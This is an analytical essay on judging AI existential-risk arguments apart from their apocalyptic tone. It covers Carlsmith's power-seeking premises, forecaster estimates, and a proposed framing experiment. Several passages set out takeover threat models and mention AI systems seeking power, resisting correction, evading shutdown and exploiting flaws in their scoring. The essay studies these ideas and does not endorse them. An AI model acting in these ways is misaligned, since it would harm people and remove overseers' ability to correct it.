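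A week after the first lecture, Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk of a takeover in the coming year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, turned this comparison into an estimate. Christiano could have meant a considerably lower figure, since anything above about 3 percent is closer to 10 than to 1 when compared as ratios. The article quoted him exactly and reported that he was speaking as a private citizen, but the headline mentioned only his connection to OpenAI. Someone who read only the headline might think this was the board's estimate.

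Patel (2026) wrote in the title of the interview *Paul Christiano* that we "could be" 12 months away from AIs able to overthrow the government. In the interview, Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at "maybe a 1/3" if development did not slow. "Could" is accurate, but it would be equally accurate if Christiano had put the chance at 1 percent.

Christiano's opening sentence was as blunt as Soares could want, but he followed it with a definition, a condition and rough odds. People who remember these will be able to judge him fairly in November 2029. If governments have slowed AI development by then and no takeover has happened, his estimate of roughly even odds will remain untested, but anyone who remembers only that AI would "probably kill most of us" will consider him another failed prophet.

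## How can the quality of an argument be separated from its genre?

A reader can separate an argument's quality from its genre by changing one while holding the other fixed. The engineer's and the preacher's versions of the AI argument allow this comparison because they contain the same premises and evidence. Most real texts have no plainly worded version to compare against, so the reader has to write one or find another check. The checks catch different mistakes, and none requires knowing whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

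### Premises with numbers attached

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Joseph Carlsmith, 2021) divides the case for such a risk into six premises about the period up to 2070. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true, then multiplied the probabilities. The premises concern AI systems that make plans, understand how gaining power would affect those plans, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power.

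Others have since given their own estimates. In 2023 the firm Good Judgment collected superforecasters' answers, and Carlsmith published them in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Lifland gave another set in *Eli’s review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 80% | 65% |
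| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% | 75% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 25% | 90% |
| This grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 5% | 80% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 95% |
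| All six together | about 5% | about 0.2% | about 30% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Nearly all of their optimism concerns what happens after someone has built a powerful system with the wrong goals. Their probabilities for the last three premises multiply to half a percent, and Carlsmith's to about 25 percent. A reader who saw only the bottom row could wrongly conclude that superforecasters doubt AI will become powerful. Carlsmith also thinks the sixth premise is largely a question of ethics, since someone could expect AI to take over and not regard that as a catastrophe.

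The list also shows how much of the argument depends on its apocalyptic features. Carlsmith doesn't treat a sudden leap in AI abilities as essential, and says the main arguments don't need any particular date. He uses the year 2070 to remind readers that many of them will live to see whether the claims were true. But the argument can't drop transformation, because that is its conclusion.

A listener can use the same method on the engineer and the preacher. Suppose that after hearing the engineer, the listener assigns a probability of 50 percent to premise 1 (AI that outdoes people within ten years), 40 percent to some such system having unintended goals, 60 percent to its seeking power, and 30 percent to its succeeding. The product is 3.6 percent. The listener assigns no number to premise 2, the speed-up, because a catastrophe could happen without it, though fast progress would leave less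 time to correct mistakes. After hearing the preacher, the listener raises only the last number, from 30 to 60 percent, which doubles the product. If the listener then checks the sermon for support for the increase, the only candidate is the word "mighty".

Carlsmith's numbers already include some doubt about genre. Carlsmith suspects that visions of the future "of this type" are usually wrong, and admits that most of the friends and colleagues Carlsmith discusses the subject with worry about it. A reader who lowers the 5 percent estimate further because it sounds like prophecy may therefore be discounting it twice for the same reason.

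### When multiplying misleads

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination for president. Silver gave each stage a 50 percent chance, for a combined chance of about 2 percent. After Trump had passed four of them, Silver's numbers implied a 25 percent chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave 74 percent. Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple-Stage Fallacy*, suggests that Silver failed to imagine how strong a candidate would look after winning the early stages. People also avoid numbers like 95 percent because they sound overconfident, so each added stage lowers the combined probability.

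Yudkowsky also criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the odds that doctors will revive frozen bodies. Kaufman replied that each probability already assumed success at the earlier steps, and he asked for more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. That request is fair, because Yudkowsky chose the Trump forecast as an example after it had started to go wrong, and events with a 2 percent chance do sometimes happen.

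The superforecasters' answers may show the same problem. Their median probabilities for the premises multiply to 0.2 percent, but when Good Judgment asked for the overall probability, their median answer was 1 percent. Part of this gap could come from multiplying medians, since the median forecaster on one premise may not be the median forecaster on the next.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that listing many routes to disaster can produce the opposite error. Suppose a campaigner names ten independent ways for AI to cause a catastrophe, and a listener gives each a 5 percent chance because anything lower feels dismissive. The chance of at least one is then 40 percent. If the right figure for each was half a percent, the total should be about 5 percent.

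Dividing the argument up in more than one way is a sensible precaution. Carlsmith restated it with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. In other versions, Carlsmith estimated the chance of avoiding catastrophe and got about 95 percent. This agreement is weak evidence because Carlsmith was trying to be consistent and had grown used to the original six premises. When Carlsmith used low and high values for every premise, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 percent.

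Lifland thinks Carlsmith's way of dividing the argument makes risk estimates too low. Readers asked how a catastrophe would happen tend to picture one AI system and the obstacles in its way, but asking how the world could reach a state where nobody will ever release a dangerous system requires them to think about every company and government that might. Carlsmith replied that asking about good outcomes in general brings in too many other issues, such as people misusing AI that works as intended. A reader could answer both questions and treat a large difference between the answers as a sign that neither is reliable.

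### Changing the words or the ending

The most obvious check is to rewrite an apocalyptic argument in plain language, but whoever rewrites it has already read the original, and its framing may affect their judgment. The check works better if one person lists the premises and writes the plain version, keeping every "probably" and "could", and a second person judges that version without having seen the original.

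AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* is a good model for such rewriting, since it presents each argument as a few short premises followed by objections. One of the ten is that humans dominate other animals because of their superior abilities, so AI with abilities superior to ours will dominate us. One objection is that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but don't seem to have dominated them. If a preacher had said that as we have done to the beasts, so it will be done to us, few listeners would have thought of that objection.

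The plain version isn't neutral either. Numbered premises look rigorous even when the evidence for them is poor, and an engineer's tone can make an argument seem more authoritative than it is. If a reader's credence differs between the versions, tone affected the reader, but the difference doesn't show which reaction was right. To find out, the reader has to identify which premise they judged differently and check whether the text gave any reason for the change.

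Another check keeps the evidence and reverses the ending. An optimistic engineer could say this:

> AI systems' measured abilities have kept rising, and within ten years they will probably do nearly all important intellectual work, including AI research, better than people. Progress could then speed up sharply, and past trends would be a poor guide. Researchers have already caught some systems exploiting flaws in their scoring, so they can find and correct such faults. A capable system with the intended goals would gain the means to achieve them. If it were capable enough, it could end disease and poverty forever.

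The first two premises are the same as before, so a reader should give them the same probabilities. Someone who finds them reasonable here but calls them science fiction when they lead to extinction is judging them by their conclusion. An alarmed reader can make the same mistake by asking how software would get a laboratory when they never asked how it would get weapons. The discovery of exploited flaws now supports hope instead of fear, so the reader should question how strongly it supports either.

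Paradise and ruin don't have to be equally likely. Paradise might require nearly all powerful systems to work as intended, whereas a single bad one could cause ruin. It is also reasonable to require less evidence for taking precautions against a danger than for counting on a benefit. But that standard applies to action and doesn't justify believing in the danger more readily.

Researchers can also remove the argument and keep the tone. AI Impacts used a sober text about music as its irrelevant control, but a test of genre needs an apocalyptic sermon about music, such as one warning that people will stop singing within ten years. Suppose this sermon raises people's credence in an AI catastrophe by 4 points and a sermon about AI raises it by 12. If the effects simply add, about 8 of the 12 points came from the argument, and the rest came from the tone or from participants' guesses about what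 the researchers wanted.

### Predictions that come due

An argument about the end of the world usually implies smaller claims about the near future, which people can check. Premise 1 of the AI argument implies that the measured abilities of AI systems will keep rising. Premises 3 and 4 imply that researchers will keep finding systems with unintended goals, and that some will resist correction in tests. Premise 5 implies very little that anyone could observe in time.

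*AI 2027* contains many such claims. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland (2026) compared them with events and concluded that progress on the quantitative measures was about 65 percent of the predicted pace. On one test of programming ability, the scenario had scores rising from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualized revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion rather than $18 billion.

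The grade depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, where the scenario did well, so Lifland averaged by category. A plain average of all 15 gives 75 percent, and the median is 84 percent. Lifland had also helped write the scenario, though anyone can redo the calculations from the published spreadsheet. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues admitted some clear misses, including a prediction that China would have brought its AI projects together by mid-2026. But by November, they calculated that if METR's latest estimate was right, AI was speeding up its own development five months ahead of the scenario.

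If an attraction to apocalyptic ideas makes people expect too much of AI, worried forecasters should have overestimated its progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* partially tests this by scoring the predictions of 421 people, three-quarters of whom saw more than a 10 percent chance that AI better than humans at every task would lead to something "extremely bad", such as extinction.

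| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Programming tasks | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of three leading AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

These worried forecasters were close on most tests of ability and much too low on revenue. They most clearly overestimated how concerned other people would be. *AI 2027* also overestimated public attention to AI, which its authors call their biggest predictive error. People who find a story gripping may expect it to grip everyone else, though two cases are too few to establish this.

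The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the 38 questions, out of 172, from the 2022 extinction forecasting tournament whose answers are known so far. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and the specialists 24.6 percent. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, such as the cost of making hydrogen with renewable electricity.

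The specialists' success on the four AI measures does not show that they are also right about extinction. The measures probably rose for the same reasons, so they amount to much less than four separate tests. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither beat a simple rule that extended current trends. The Institute found no significant correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their views on long-term risk.

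Some predictions don't help show which side has better judgment. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked a panel whether AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert said 62 percent and the median superforecaster 70 percent. If such an event happened, many people would call it proof that the prophets of doom were right. But it would be weak evidence of which group is better at judging extinction risk, because both expected it.

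### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, think governments should ignore estimates like Carlsmith's. They see only three ways to justify a probability to a skeptic. The first is to count similar events, as car insurers do, but Narayanan and Kapoor think no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. The second is to use a reliable theory. Scientists estimate asteroid risk by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts to rare large ones, then calculating how big an impact would darken the skies and ruin harvests. There is no comparable theory of how people might lose control of AI. That leaves personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

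They argue that a good track record can't make such judgments trustworthy. A forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event but never reports less than 1 percent would call a one-in-a-million danger a 1 percent risk, 10,000 times too high. Yet on nearly all ordinary events, this forecaster would agree with one who always reports the true probability. Showing reliably that the first forecaster was worse would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

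Narayanan and Kapoor also make the political argument that a government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation, and that a forecaster's hunch isn't one. They don't object to forecasts of AI milestones, because these can be checked against outcomes often enough for people to learn which forecasters to trust.

All this is a strong case against using the bottom row of the table to set policy, since the same six premises led to estimates of 0.2, 5 and 30 percent. It is a weaker case against using the rows above. Carlsmith said he hoped to make disagreement more productive, and a government can use those rows to decide what to investigate. If the main dispute is whether a trillion-dollar accident would grow into a complete loss of control, officials can study how such accidents spread and who could stop them, without settling on a probability.

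Their skepticism also applies to their own conclusions. They write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and a reader asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. They deliberately leave out reasons why forecasters might set the risk too low, because they think people who want to limit freedom carry the burden of proof. That may be a good principle for making laws, but it isn't evidence that the risk is small.

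### Eleven skeptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who were skeptical of AI risk and people who were concerned about it to find out why they disagreed. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The eleven concerned participants were specialists recommended by the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by members of the effective altruism community. They all spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts, and arguing online and in video calls. The median skeptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Their main task was to find "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100.

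The two groups' views hardly converged. The median skeptic's estimate went from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25 to 20 percent. The skeptics had little to do with even that drop. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

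Misunderstanding doesn't explain the stalemate, because each side could summarize the other's arguments well. Different expectations for the next few years explain little of it. One of the best cruxes was whether evaluators would find AI systems before 2030 that could act on their own, including by evading shutdown. The Institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average. Both groups said they would learn a lot from whether their own peers had changed their minds by 2030.

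The groups still disagreed on four questions, which match the premises of the AI argument fairly closely: how soon AI will far exceed human abilities, how often it will develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would be hard even for an advanced system, and how well society will respond. These disagreements reflected more general outlooks. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often driven others extinct.

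When the Institute asked about the next thousand years, the two groups' estimates were much closer. The median skeptic gave a 30 percent chance that AI would do severe harm, and the median concerned participant gave 40 percent. This suggests that much of the dispute is about how soon the harm would come. However, the question also covered more outcomes, such as very low well-being and a halving of the population, so the longer period may not be the only reason the estimates were closer.

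A person who assumes that change is slow will discount any apocalyptic argument before hearing its details. This could be good judgment about how history works or a habit of dismissing the genre. The collaboration can't show which, because everyone involved knew from the start what each argument would conclude.

### The missing experiment

An experiment could separate an argument's quality from its genre by varying the two independently. Researchers would write a strong and a weak version of an argument, put each into plain and apocalyptic language, and randomly assign each participant one of the four texts. They should tell participants that the wording was chosen at random, so that nobody has good reason to treat the tone as a clue to what the writer knows. Participants would then all rate how likely the conclusion is on the same scale, since switching from percentages to odds can change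 answers greatly.

Let P<sub>s</sub> and P<sub>w</sub> be the average credences after the plain strong and plain weak texts, and A<sub>s</sub> and A<sub>w</sub> the averages after the apocalyptic ones. Then

level shift = (A<sub>s</sub> + A<sub>w</sub>) / 2 − (P<sub>s</sub> + P<sub>w</sub>) / 2

loss of discrimination = (P<sub>s</sub> − P<sub>w</sub>) − (A<sub>s</sub> − A<sub>w</sub>).

The table gives invented results.

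| | Strong argument | Weak argument | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 30% | 15% | 22.5% | 15 points |
| Apocalyptic | 34% | 28% | 31% | 6 points |

The preacher's tone raises belief in the strong argument by 4 points and in the weak one by 13. Average belief therefore rises by 8.5 points, and the gap between the two arguments shrinks by 9.

Loss of discrimination is also easier to interpret than a level shift. If apocalyptic language raises every credence by 8.5 points, readers may believe too much after the apocalyptic version or too little after the plain one, and researchers can't tell which without knowing the right credence. But they only need to know which argument is stronger to count it as a fault when apocalyptic language narrows the gap between readers' credences after the stronger and weaker arguments.

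They would need a large sample to see it, though. Suppose individual answers typically vary by about 25 points around the average. By the usual standards, about 270 participants would be enough to detect the rise of 8.5 points, but detecting the 9-point loss of discrimination would take about 970. With a smaller sample, researchers could easily detect the rise, miss the loss of discrimination, and wrongly conclude that people can still tell good arguments from bad.

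The result can also depend on whether researchers compare percentage points or odds. If a sermon doubles everyone's odds, a credence of 1 percent becomes about 2 percent, and a credence of 10 percent becomes about 18 percent. The gap grows from 9 points to 16, even though both odds doubled. Researchers should therefore also compare odds. In the invented results, the odds after the strong argument are 2.4 times those after the weak one in plain language, but only 1.3 times in apocalyptic language, so the loss appears on both scales.

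The study could also include sermons and plain texts about an unrelated topic, to show the effect of tone alone. Asking participants for their views beforehand would show whether the same sermon alarms some listeners and amuses others, depending on their existing views. Using several arguments and several writers would keep one unusually good sermon writer from skewing the result, and a second survey a month later would show whether any effect lasted.

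### Who decides which argument is strong?

Researchers can't define the strong argument as the one that persuades more people, because persuasion is what they want to explain. They shouldn't rely on their own opinion either, since it may depend on how much they fear AI.

The safest method is to weaken an argument in a way both sides would recognize. The strong version could support premise 3 with repeated experiments by independent laboratories in which training produced goals nobody intended. The weak version would keep the other premises but replace the experiments with one programmer's story about a chatbot. Whatever someone thinks of AI risk, one story is worse evidence than many experiments. A writer could also break the reasoning, such as by arguing directly from "AI will have large effects" to "AI could kill everyone". AI Impacts lists a similar argument and replies that electricity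 has large effects too.

A panel of skeptics and worried experts could then check the result. They would see the numbered premises and the evidence for each, but not the sermons. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) would help them because it organizes the evidence by claims close to Carlsmith's premises. Researchers would keep only the pairs that both camps rank in the same order. The forecasters' collaboration suggests this is possible, since its members understood arguments they didn't accept.

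### Why "soon" can't be edited out

To study imminence, discontinuity and transformation separately, researchers would have to vary the wording of each while keeping its claim the same. If each has a plain and a vivid wording, there are eight combinations. Writing each combination with both a strong and a weak argument would produce sixteen texts.

| Feature | Plain wording | Vivid wording of the same claim | A different claim |
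|---|---|---|---|
| Imminence | Within ten years | Before today's eight-year-olds turn eighteen | Within fifty years |
| Discontinuity | Progress could speed up sharply | The break with all we have known could be sudden | Progress will keep its present pace |
| Transformation | Human extinction | The end of humankind | A disaster from which people recover |

An editor who calms a text down by using the last column changes its argument. For the listener who reached 3.6 percent after hearing the engineer, moving the deadline from ten years to fifty makes the arrival of very capable AI more likely, say 80 percent instead of 50. But researchers also get forty more years to find a reliable training method, so the chance of unintended goals might fall from 40 percent to 20. The product is then 2.9 percent. Changing "soon" affects two premises in opposite directions, so an editor who treats the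 word as decoration can't predict the net result.

The same is true of speed. The Institute's 2026 panel estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert's estimate was 2 percent if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and 10 percent if it is rapid. These are personal judgments of the kind that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust, but they give researchers a rough benchmark. If an argument persuades a listener that progress will be rapid and their estimate of the risk rises fivefold, they are reacting much as the experts did. If their estimate doesn't change, they may be ignoring part of the argument.
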